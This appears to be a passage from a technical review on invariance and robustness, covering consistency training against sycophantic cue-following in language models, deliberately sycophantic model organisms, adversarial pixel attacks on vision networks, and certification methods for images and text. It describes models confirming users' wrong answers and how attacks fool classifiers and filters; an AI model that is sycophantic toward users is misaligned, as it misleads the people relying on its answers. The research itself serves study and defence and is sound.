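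This is the kind of partial invariance that Azulay and Weiss found in vision, but the tasks and the phrasings both changed, so either change could have caused the failure. Even for the most stable of the four models, the gap between scores on its best and worst phrasings was about a third of its average score.

### What happens when the user is right?

A model that gives the same answer whatever the user suggests can't benefit from a correct suggestion. Tests for sycophancy usually don't reveal this drawback because they include only wrong suggestions.

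Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four training methods in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They define a cue as text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each with a cue at the beginning. Two of the methods were answer matching and activation matching. The third, attention matching, aligns how strongly tokens attend to one another. The fourth, rate matching, trains the model to give the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

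All four methods made the models follow wrong cues less. Before training, Gemma followed 49% of wrong cues on questions it could otherwise answer. After training, it followed between 9% and 26%, depending on the method. Llama's share fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%. These figures are for new questions with the kind of cue used in training.

The main test used questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training when it was given no cue. Gupta and colleagues then added a cue suggesting either the correct answer or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training. The figures before training differ between methods because each method leaves a slightly different set of questions.

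| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Activation matching | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention matching | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Even before training, the models had little ability to tell the two apart. They followed correct cues only 2 to 10 points more often (first column), which is unsurprising on questions they couldn't answer. The training therefore removed the benefit that a model gets from a user who knows more than it does, but it didn't destroy good judgement about cues.

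How large that benefit is depends on the user. Suppose a model gives option B a probability p, and the user suggests B. If users pick the correct one of four options with probability r and otherwise choose a wrong one at random, the probability that B is correct becomes

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)/3).

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.8, this is 84%, so the model should follow the user. With r = 0.25, it stays at 30%, so the suggestion gives the model no information. Only 20% of the training cues were correct, so ignoring them was close to the best policy on that data. But the consistency objective doesn't include r, so it would also teach the model to ignore users who were right 80% of the time.

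Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the targets for answer matching. One version used the formula above with r = 0.8. Another used the answer key to accept correct cues and reject wrong ones. They counted a model as selective only if training reduced how often it followed correct cues by at most half as much as it reduced how often it followed wrong ones. On Gemma, the ratio of the first reduction to the second was 1.26 with ordinary answer matching, 1.45 with the formula and 1.06 with the answer key. Both changes mainly weakened the training's effect on all cues.

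### A fix that depends on where the cue is

The models also failed to learn a general rule against following cues. When the cue came at the start of the prompt, as in training, activation matching cut the rate at which both models followed wrong cues by over 90%. When the same cue came at the very end, the reduction was less than 10%. Answer matching made Llama follow cues at the end more often than it had before training. Placing the training cues at several positions made answer matching work for cues at the end too, but it halved the effect at the start for Llama and did not make the model selective.

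Rate matching on Llama was the exception, removing 97% at the start and 62% at the end. On Gemma, rate matching showed why training for consistency also needs something to stop the model from giving every question the same answer. At five of the seven learning rates that Gupta and colleagues tried (the learning rate sets the size of each training step), the model gave the same letter, or no readable letter, on at least 95% of questions. Even the version they selected answered D more than half the time, and a model that favours D will seem to resist every cue for A, B or C.

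A control experiment suggests that agreement between prompts is only part of what changes the models. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on its own answers to the plain questions, without cues. This had two thirds of the effect that answer matching had on the trained cue, but the same training made Llama follow cues more.

These models are small and give one-letter answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to current assistants. But Gupta and colleagues cite a similar loss in two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which Tang and Khanna (2026) trained with a method much like answer matching. Gupta and colleagues also cite a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used cues that were correct half the time and rewarded correct answers instead of agreement. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right, but the method needs an answer key, which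 consistency training was meant to avoid.

### Copying a fault

Consistency training spreads whatever the model does on the plain prompt, so it should help only if that behaviour is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too.

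Activation matching raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. Answer matching raised it by 10.0 points, but the results varied so much that the increase could be due to chance. Both methods sharply reduced two of the three other faults that Africa and Mani studied, so the effect depends on the fault.

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the Gemini result to how the models behaved before training. Gemini usually answered plain questions well, but their own models were already sycophantic, often even in the answers used as training targets. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully fit their sample training pair, because its plain question states no opinion for the model to agree with.

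The effect depends on the model's earlier training, though. Across the methods tested, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models that had learned only to predict text, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in versions already trained as assistants. The danger is therefore greatest when developers apply consistency training before teaching the model how to behave.

### Who decides what should not matter?

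Irpan and colleagues point out that whoever writes the training pairs still has to choose the plain prompts and the changes that the model should ignore. Sadrieh checked every phrasing by hand and removed those that changed the task or made it unsolvable. One of these was "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", with "other location" as the expected answer.

Pres and colleagues suggest that language models could judge whether two responses are consistent and help produce the related prompts. This would save a lot of work, but Subasic and colleagues found that models that grade text are themselves sensitive to wording. The grading models' errors would become part of the rule that the new model learns.

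Some decisions about what a model should ignore depend on values, so comparing the meanings of two prompts cannot settle them. In one of Africa and Mani's training pairs, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. The second version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and training teaches the model to respond as if that sentence were absent. A developer may reasonably want this, since an emergency fund should be kept safe. But a financial adviser would normally ask about a client's attitude to risk and take the answer into account.

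A user's opinion raises the same difficulty. It may be a guess, but a nurse's opinion about a patient's symptoms may be the best evidence in the prompt. Both can be worded "I think the answer is B", so a rule based on wording can't separate them. Developers can at least test a model with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones to measure what they have taught it to ignore. Vision researchers face a similar problem when networks ignore changes to a picture that alter its correct label.

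## Can more invariance make a model less robust?

Making a model ignore one kind of change to a picture may make it more vulnerable to another. Researchers usually test this with a pixel attack, in which someone who knows the network's weights slightly adjusts many pixels to produce a wrong label. They limit either the largest change to any one pixel or the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

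Invariance could do harm in two ways. Invariance to shifts can make pixel attacks easier, and training against pixel attacks can make a network so insensitive that it keeps the same label even when the picture has changed to show something else.

### A white dot or a black dot

In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) study a task with only two pictures. One shows a white dot on grey, and the other shows a black dot in the same place. Each picture has d pixels, with values of 0 for grey, 1 for white and −1 for black.

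A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score and compares the score with a threshold. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 makes classifiers comparable. The margin is the gap between the scores of the two classes. Here the best classifier puts all its weight on the dot's pixel. The scores are 1 and −1, so the margin is 2, and an attacker has to turn the dot grey to reach the threshold.

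Now require the classifier to give every cyclic shift of a picture the same label. The dot can be anywhere, so the best classifier gives every pixel the same weight, 1/√d. The scores become 1/√d and −1/√d, and the margin shrinks to 2/√d. That is about 0.07 for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels and 0.009 for one of 224 by 224. To reach the threshold from the white dot, an attacker can darken every pixel by 1/d, a change of length

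√(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d.

In the larger picture, each pixel changes by only 1/50,176, which nobody could see.

The same limit applies to all pictures. Let w be the list of weights and xˢ the picture x shifted by s places. Over all d shifts, each weight meets each pixel exactly once, so the average score is

(1/d) Σₛ w · xˢ = (1/d) (Σᵢ wᵢ)(Σⱼ xⱼ).

If a linear classifier puts every shift of a picture on the same side of its threshold, the average of those shifts is on that side too, and that average depends only on the picture's average brightness. The classifier can therefore separate two classes and all their shifts only if every picture in one class has a higher average brightness than every picture in the other. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog had the same average brightness, it could not tell them apart under every shift.

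### How far the result extends to networks

Neural networks are not linear, but Singla and colleagues prove a related result for infinitely wide two-layer networks. When trained on one picture and its negative, a convolutional network with global average pooling learns to use only average brightness, whereas a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, does not. Trained networks of ordinary width behaved similarly on the dots. The fully connected network's answer flipped after a change of length about 1, and the convolutional network's after a change of about 1/√d.

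Shift invariance alone does not force the margin to shrink this much. A classifier that adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels is also fully invariant, since it gives 1 for a white dot anywhere and −1 for a black dot anywhere. The smallest change that brings the white dot's score down to zero is to dim the dot to ½ and darken another pixel to −½. This change has a length of about 0.71, whatever the size of the picture. Most of the shrinkage in the dot example therefore comes from relying on average brightness.

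Singla and colleagues' results on real data are experimental. Their best-controlled test used a one-layer CNN on MNIST's handwritten digits. Changing only how far the picture wrapped around at its edges raised the network's consistency under shifts from 18% to 98%. The more shift-invariant versions were less robust to pixel attacks.

The pattern also held for larger models. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early CNN, had a consistency of 78%, compared with over 85% for the other CNNs, and it resisted attacks better. Two vision transformers were less consistent and more robust than two ResNets. But these models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that shift invariance caused the difference in robustness.

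In one of Singla and colleagues' own experiments, the effect reversed. They used artificial signals, with 50 patterns in each class, and measured the average length of the change needed to alter a network's answer.

| Signals | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves of different frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random pattern produces many new patterns, which can bring the classes closer together. A shifted wave, however, is just a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the classes stay apart. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance makes a model less robust when it reduces the margin between classes.

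The gains in *Alias-Free Convnets* do not settle the question, because they concern worst-case shifts, not pixel attacks.

### Resisting rotations and pixel attacks together

A trade-off can also arise because different attacks disable different clues. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for an artificial task with one reliable pixel and many weakly informative ones. Small changes to every pixel can cancel out the weak clues, so a model that resists such changes has to use the reliable pixel. But shifts of up to three pixels can move that pixel to any of 49 positions and hide it among the others. A model can resist the shifts by ignoring those positions, but then it has only the weak clues.

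In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues prove a similar result for another artificial task and look for the trade-off in real networks. Training on larger rotations made both ordinary and group-convolutional CNNs less robust to pixel attacks, and training against stronger pixel attacks made predicted labels less stable under rotation. The table gives the accuracy of a VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The attacks change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

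| Training | Original pictures | Random rotations | Pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | under 0.1% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Both together | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adding rotations to the training against attacks cut accuracy under attack from 44.9% to 32.8%, but accuracy on the original pictures fell even more steeply. Of the pictures each network classified correctly without an attack, the network trained without rotations still got 56% right under attack, and the one trained with rotations got 60%. So the combined task was harder for the network, but attacks were no more likely to change its correct answers.

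The last row shows that better training can recover part of the loss. Training on rotations first and attacks afterwards didn't work, because accuracy on rotated pictures fell back to 33.2%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) similarly found that alternating between kinds of attack gave a better balance, but the best joint model still did worse than specialised ones in almost every setting.

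Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that building symmetry into networks makes them more robust. They built a ten-layer CNN with quarter-turn symmetry in every convolution and did not train it against attacks. It classified 52.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when attacks changed each pixel by up to 3% of its range. An ordinary CNN trained against attacks scored 54.0%.

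This is a surprisingly high score for an undefended network, since Kamath and colleagues' undefended VGG16 scored under 0.1% at almost the same limit. Wang and colleagues used only standard attacks, which follow the network's gradients and can fail when those gradients are misleading, even if another attack would succeed. The benefit also depended on the network's design. When Wang and colleagues attacked pictures with added blur, noise and similar faults, one of four partly symmetric networks did better than the ordinary CNN and three did worse.

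Their theory doesn't explain a general gain in robustness either, because it shows only that a rotation-equivariant network is equally sensitive to pixel changes at every orientation, not that this sensitivity is low. Learned invariance doesn't undo pixel attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), images altered by a standard attack kept their wrong label about 95% of the time when they were randomly changed in ways the network had learned to ignore during training.

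### When the label should have changed

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study the opposite failure. Let f(x) be the model's label for a picture x, let O(x) be the label that people give it, and let x* be a slightly altered version. An ordinary pixel attack changes the model's label but not people's. In an invariance-based adversarial example,

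f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x).

For instance, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while an overly insensitive model still answers "3".

Training against pixel attacks assumes that no change within the chosen limit alters the correct label. If a change does alter it, a model that gives the same answer before and after will get either the original or the changed image wrong. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph's pixel values by the same overall amount as imperceptible noise. A smaller limit avoids the problem but leaves the model vulnerable to larger changes that people would not notice.

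A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every picture would be closer to all the pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different label. Anyone with one labelled example of each class could then classify a new picture correctly by finding the nearest example.

Tramèr and colleagues tested for this failure on MNIST, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program altered 100 digits to resemble similar digits from other classes, and one of the researchers altered 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of those altered by hand.

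The developers of one tested model had proved that, for at least 87% of the standard test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could stop it from giving the original label. On the program's 100 pictures, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had relabelled 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that never changed its answer would be expected to have the same rates of agreement. The proof was correct, but the label it guaranteed was wrong wherever the digit itself had changed.

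On the program's successful examples, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a model designed to resist attacks. A limit of 0.4 is very large, which makes the failure easier to produce, but networks trained with limits below 0.1 also did worse than the undefended one.

Overly insensitive models can still score well on MNIST because its digits are very uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes in brightness hardly affect that count. Training on shifted and rotated digits made such models agree with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network. Training a model to ignore irrelevant changes can therefore help it respond to changes that alter the correct answer.

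Training on invariance-based examples can also help. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) found that training against pixel attacks raised a network's accuracy under those attacks from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on Tramèr and colleagues' handmade examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave 79.0% accuracy under pixel attacks and 71.0% on the handmade examples. Rauter and colleagues used human labels for the combined training because they found that the program's own labels were often unreliable.

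### Can small changes alter what people see in photographs?

Small pixel changes can also change the correct label of a natural image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that their most robust model had misclassified. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the pictures, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people made the same mistake. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

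Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly identify about 90% of all the attacked test pictures. The estimate is rough, because the three people tested all belonged to the research team and it assumes that they would recognise every picture the model got right. They also misidentified some pictures before the attack, because CIFAR-10's pictures are tiny.

Small changes to a picture can alter what people see in it, and low resolution is not the only cause. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small changes designed with robust networks could strongly alter the category people saw, while changes designed with ordinary networks could not. A model that kept its original label on such pictures would score well on a standard robustness test even though its answer was wrong.

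### Which changes are safe to ignore?

A model can ignore all cyclic shifts and still tell different pictures apart, because each picture's orbit, the set of its shifted versions, is limited. Small pixel changes do not stay within a fixed limit when combined, since two changes of 0.01 can add up to 0.02. A model that ignored changes of 0.01 to every possible picture would have to give all pictures the same label, because enough small steps lead from any picture to any other. Designers can therefore require robustness to pixel changes only around particular pictures, and only within a distance at which the correct label stays the same.

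A model can safely ignore a transformation if it preserves the correct answer for every input the model will meet and does not bring inputs with different answers too close together. Small shifts that keep the object in view usually preserve the answer. Quarter turns preserve it for microscope images of tissue but not for handwritten digits. Where orientation already varies in the data, ignoring it may even improve ordinary accuracy. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found such an improvement on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

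A designer can check a proposed invariance in four ways:

1. **Ask people to label transformed inputs without seeing the originals.** Someone should also try to change the correct label by hand within the allowed range, since the program in Tramèr and colleagues' study missed many possible changes.
2. **Measure how close the classes come.** For two inputs with different labels, find the smallest distance between any of their transformed versions. In the dot example, this falls only from 2 to √2, so shift invariance leaves plenty of room between the classes.
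3. **Train the same network with and without the invariance, and attack both.** The trained CNN in the dot example was far more fragile than that distance requires, so measuring distances is not enough. The attacks should include some that do not rely on gradients.
4. **Include changes that should alter the answer.** A model that keeps its label on these is too insensitive, just as a language model can learn to ignore correct suggestions along with wrong ones.

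## What can symmetry contribute to a robustness guarantee?

These checks can reveal that a model is fragile, but a model that passes them may still fail on an untested input. Claims of robustness can rest on three kinds of evidence. A proof from the architecture covers every input because it follows from how the layers work. A certificate covers a stated set of changes to one input, and a new one must be computed for each further input. A statistical estimate, based on a random sample of changes, puts an upper bound on how often the answer changes but can't rule out that an untested change would alter it.

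### What a built-in invariance proves

The adaptive-sampling networks described earlier are exactly invariant to cyclic shifts by whole pixels, so running one once on a 224-by-224-pixel image gives its label for all 50,176 shifted versions. If that label is wrong, it is wrong for all of them. The guarantee also covers only these shifted versions, so the network may label an image differently if it shifts and also picks up a little noise.

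Suppose we have shown by another method that noise of length up to ε never changes the label f(x) of a picture x. Then f(x*) = f(x) for any picture x* within ε of x. Shift invariance gives f(gx*) = f(x*) = f(x) for every shift g, so the certificate also covers noise combined with shifts. It covers a ball of radius ε around each of the 50,176 shifted copies of x, rather than just the one around x.

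Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, extend this argument to equivariant tasks. One of their examples is predicting a path from drone footage, where the predicted path should turn when the drone turns. They call a prediction robust if, for every x* within ε of x and every g in the group,

distance between f(x) and g′⁻¹f(gx*) ≤ δ.

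Here g′⁻¹ turns the output back before the comparison. If the network is equivariant, f(gx*) = g′f(x*), so g′⁻¹f(gx*) = f(x*) and g drops out. This leaves the ordinary condition for noise, which existing methods can check.

The same result helps with graphs. Renumbering a graph's nodes can change much of the table that lists its edges without changing the graph itself. If a network is equivariant to renumbering and has a certificate for k changed edges, the certificate also covers every graph produced by changing k edges and then renumbering the nodes. Checking whether a particular graph belongs to that set can be extremely slow, but the guarantee holds without this check.

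A method that certifies robustness to noise must also preserve the network's symmetry. Randomized smoothing, a common method for large networks, runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote over the answers. If the noise is independent and equally strong at every pixel, its distribution is unchanged by a cyclic shift or a quarter turn, so the vote preserves the network's symmetry under these transformations. In practice the vote uses a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

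If a model respects a symmetry, a robustness guarantee for one input also holds for every version of that input the symmetry can produce, but the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes to any of them. Schuchardt and colleagues tested a network that predicts the forces on atoms. When the atoms moved by up to 2 femtometres, the average guaranteed limit on the change in the predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average error. The same limit holds for every orientation of the molecule. But 2 femtometres is only about the width of a proton, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the width of an atom.

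Building in a symmetry can even shrink the ball around each point. In the white-dot example, shift invariance made the network far easier to fool with noise. Extending the guarantee also requires knowing that the task has the symmetry.

### Certificates for shifts and rotations

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted smoothing to rotations and shifts by randomising the transformation as well as the pixels. To label a picture, their method turns it by many random angles from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and returns the network's most frequent answer. Suppose the top label has a probability of at least p and the runner-up has at most q. If rotations combined exactly, no rotation smaller than

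R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

could change the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 30°, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R is about 38°.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible network with these probabilities, which gives the correct label at every angle below 38° and one particular wrong label at every angle above it. The angles above 38° make up 10% of the original bell curve. Turning the picture by 38° centres the curve on that boundary, so the two labels become equally likely. After any smaller turn, the correct label is still more likely.

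The guarantee from smoothing ends when the two bell curves overlap too little. Symmetrization has no such limit, because it averages over the whole group.

The argument requires a turn of 38° followed by a random turn of β to give the same result as a single turn of 38° + β. Interpolation makes this false for pixel images, so Fischer and colleagues bound the difference between the two resulting images. They then add pixel noise to make the network insensitive to differences of that size.

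Interpolation causes a second problem when someone receives a picture that an attacker may already have rotated. With pixel noise, certifying the received picture is enough, because the distance between it and the original is the same in both directions. But because of interpolation, turning a rotated picture back doesn't restore the original. One of Fischer and colleagues' methods therefore works out every original that could have produced the received picture, which takes a lot of computation and makes the certificates weaker.

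Requiring a proof greatly lowered the results on ImageNet. Smoothing an ordinary network over angles, without allowing for interpolation, raised its accuracy under rotation attacks of up to 30° from 56% to 76%, but gave no guarantee. When Fischer and colleagues allowed for interpolation, they certified between 6% and 16% of pictures at 30°, and 50% on an easier version with ten categories. They estimated the interpolation error for these photographs from random rotations, so even these certificates formally cover only random attacks.

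### Covering every angle

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certifies rotations without combining them. As the angle increases from −30° to 30°, the picture traces a path through the space of all possible pictures. *TSS* certifies the label at closely spaced points on this path against pixel noise, which gives a ball around each point within which the label stays the same. A limit on how fast the picture changes with the angle shows whether the balls cover the whole path. If they do, and all the balls have the same label, no angle in the range can change it.

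The table gives their results for 500 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns show accuracy under the strongest attacks that they tried.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed network, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Rotation, up to 30° either way | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
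| Resizing, up to 30% either way | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because a better attack may exist. The smoothed network's worst-case accuracy under rotation is therefore between about 30% and 38%, while the ordinary network's could be from 0% to 37%. For resizing, the ordinary network resisted the attacks better than the smoothed one, but nobody knows how it would do against stronger attacks.

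Li and colleagues treat whole-pixel shifts as an easier case, because two shifts combine into a third without interpolation. This holds exactly for cyclic shifts, but not for the shifts they describe, which fill the gaps with mirror images of the picture. Moving the row 1, 2, 3 one place to the right with mirror padding gives 1, 1, 2, and moving it back gives 1, 2, 2 instead of the original row. Unless their code handles the border differently, the 50.0% for shifts isn't a strict guarantee.

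Whole-pixel shifts can also be checked more simply, by testing them all. There are only about 31,400 shifts of up to 100 pixels, so this takes fewer passes through the network than the 100,000 random samples that Li and colleagues use for each picture, and it leaves no sampling error. A network that is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts needs only one pass to cover them.

Later methods cover more kinds of change. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) handles changes that have no simple formula, such as pixelation, by training a second network to imitate them. The certificate applies directly to the imitation, so it covers the real change only if the imitation is accurate enough. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies combinations of changes such as blur, brightness and shifts. For shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction on ImageNet, it reports a certified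 accuracy of 49%, compared with 45% for GSmooth and 28% for TSS. Li and colleagues reported 50.0% for longer shifts, so the choice of networks and settings seems to matter at least as much as the method.

### Recent proofs without sampling

Some recent deterministic methods calculate limits on each pixel's value over a whole range of transformations and follow those limits through the network, so the result doesn't depend on random samples. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present a tool that does this for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and report that it is faster and more precise than earlier ones. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) applies this kind of proof to networks that steer a system using camera images, and allows several objects in the view to change in different ways.

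A real camera also moves in three dimensions, which changes the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests standard benchmark networks against such movements. The table gives the share of cases in which the method proved that no turn of up to 5° would change the label.

| Camera movement | Digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs |
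|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, which rotates the picture | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up or down | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, left or right | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Certificates for rotating a flat picture are evidently poor predictors of robustness to other camera movements. The zeros for traffic signs don't prove that those networks fail on every sign. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign checks, so those cases are undecided.

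Built-in symmetry could extend certificates for rotations in the image plane to more angles. Turning a square picture by 100° about its centre gives the same pixels as turning it by 10° and then by a quarter turn, because a quarter turn only rearranges the pixels. If a network were exactly invariant to quarter turns, a certificate for every angle up to 45° in either direction would cover the full circle.

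### Certificates for edited text

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) randomises word deletions, because text has no angle to randomise. It deletes each word with a fixed probability between 80% and 95%, has a language model classify what is left, and takes a vote over thousands of these fragments. The certificate covers up to r single-word insertions, deletions or replacements.

Deletion works because it can hide an edit. Suppose two texts differ in r replaced words, and let d be the probability of deleting any one word. With probability dʳ, all r of those words disappear, and what remains of the two texts is the same. A label's share of the vote can therefore differ by at most 1 − dʳ between the texts. If the top label leads the runner-up by L, it stays ahead as long as

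2(1 − dʳ) < L.

With d = 0.9 and a lead of 0.9, r can be at most 5, and a unanimous vote would raise that limit only to 6. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius also holds for mixtures of replacements, insertions and deletions.

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, smoothed model | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 words | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 edits |
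| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 edits |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 edits |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 edits |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 words | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 edits |

The two medians of 6 edits come from models with a deletion rate of 90%, so they are at the maximum. Accuracy falls most on film reviews, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because sentiment can depend on a single word, such as "not".

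Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that roughly the same number of words remains in most texts. On average, this increased the mean radius by more than 50%, and it increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each additional edit adds six or seven orders of magnitude, so the largest gain is equivalent to four or five edits.

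### Why a few edits are not a paraphrase

Edit distance measures changes in words, not in meaning. The AdaptDel paper itself describes it as a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning. Compare two changes to the sentence "The film is worth watching":

- "You should see this movie" means much the same, but it takes five edits because the sentences have no words in common.
- "The film is not worth watching" means the opposite, but it takes one edit.

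A certificate for two edits would cover the contradiction but not the paraphrase. If the label were right for the original sentence, the certificate would guarantee a wrong label for the contradiction, as with the certified digit labels that stayed the same after people had turned one digit into another. A larger radius wouldn't help, because any two five-word sentences are at most five edits apart. A certificate for five edits would therefore require the same label for every five-word sentence.

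This problem also affects filters that block harmful requests. "Help me report a scam" and "Help me run a scam" differ by one word. If a filter is certified to keep its decision when any one word in either sentence is changed, it must block both or allow both, and one of those decisions will be wrong.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces random words with synonyms instead of deleting them, to try to stay closer to the original meaning. A language model first removes unimportant words from the text. A program then makes many versions with synonyms, groups them by meaning and keeps the largest group. The method takes a vote over a language model's answers to the versions in that group. It needs no access to the model's weights, so Wang and colleagues could apply it to ChatGPT-3.5. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news and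 1.16 for mathematics problems, slightly more than for earlier methods.

These radii cover only replaced words, not even a single inserted one. They also apply to the shortened text, not the text the user wrote. The proof includes a factor for how often the answer changes when an altered word remains in the text. That factor could be as high as 1, but Wang and colleagues estimate it from the original text by assuming that two events are approximately independent. The proof also assumes that replacing an altered word hides the alteration. Deletion does hide it, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so "good" and "bad" would lead to different synonyms. The radii are therefore better understood as estimates than as guarantees.

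An exact symmetry could strengthen a text certificate. Set-LLM, for example, gives the same answer for every order of a question's options. If random deletion were used to certify such a model against two edits, the certificate would also cover two edits followed by any reordering of the options, because random deletion applies to every option in the same way and so preserves the symmetry.

### What 300 paraphrases can show

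Suppose a tester draws 300 random paraphrases of a question from a paraphrasing program, and the model's answer never changes. If a share p of the program's paraphrases changed the answer, the chance of seeing no changes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. If one answer had changed, this upper limit would be about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 paraphrases without a change.

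Smoothing methods use the same kind of calculation, a Clopper–Pearson interval, to estimate shares of a vote, but they also use a theorem to extend the result from the sample to every input in a stated set. The theorem depends on how often two inputs lead to the same random versions. For reordered options, averaging over all orders makes the two sets of versions identical. For rotations, the bell curves overlap by a known amount, and for r replaced words, at least a share dʳ of the deletions give the same fragments. For a paraphrasing program, nobody knows how much the outputs for two different prompts overlap, so even a unanimous vote over paraphrases has no certified radius. Tahmasebi and Weber's bound, in which the number of rewritings needed grows with log|G|, doesn't apply to paraphrases because it requires an exact group.

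The 1% limit applies only to the kind of paraphrases the program writes. If it writes formal English, the test doesn't cover slang or spelling mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, so it doesn't apply if the program writes all 300 in one list and makes each different from the last. And if some paraphrases change the meaning of the question, the test counts justified changes in the answer along with errors.

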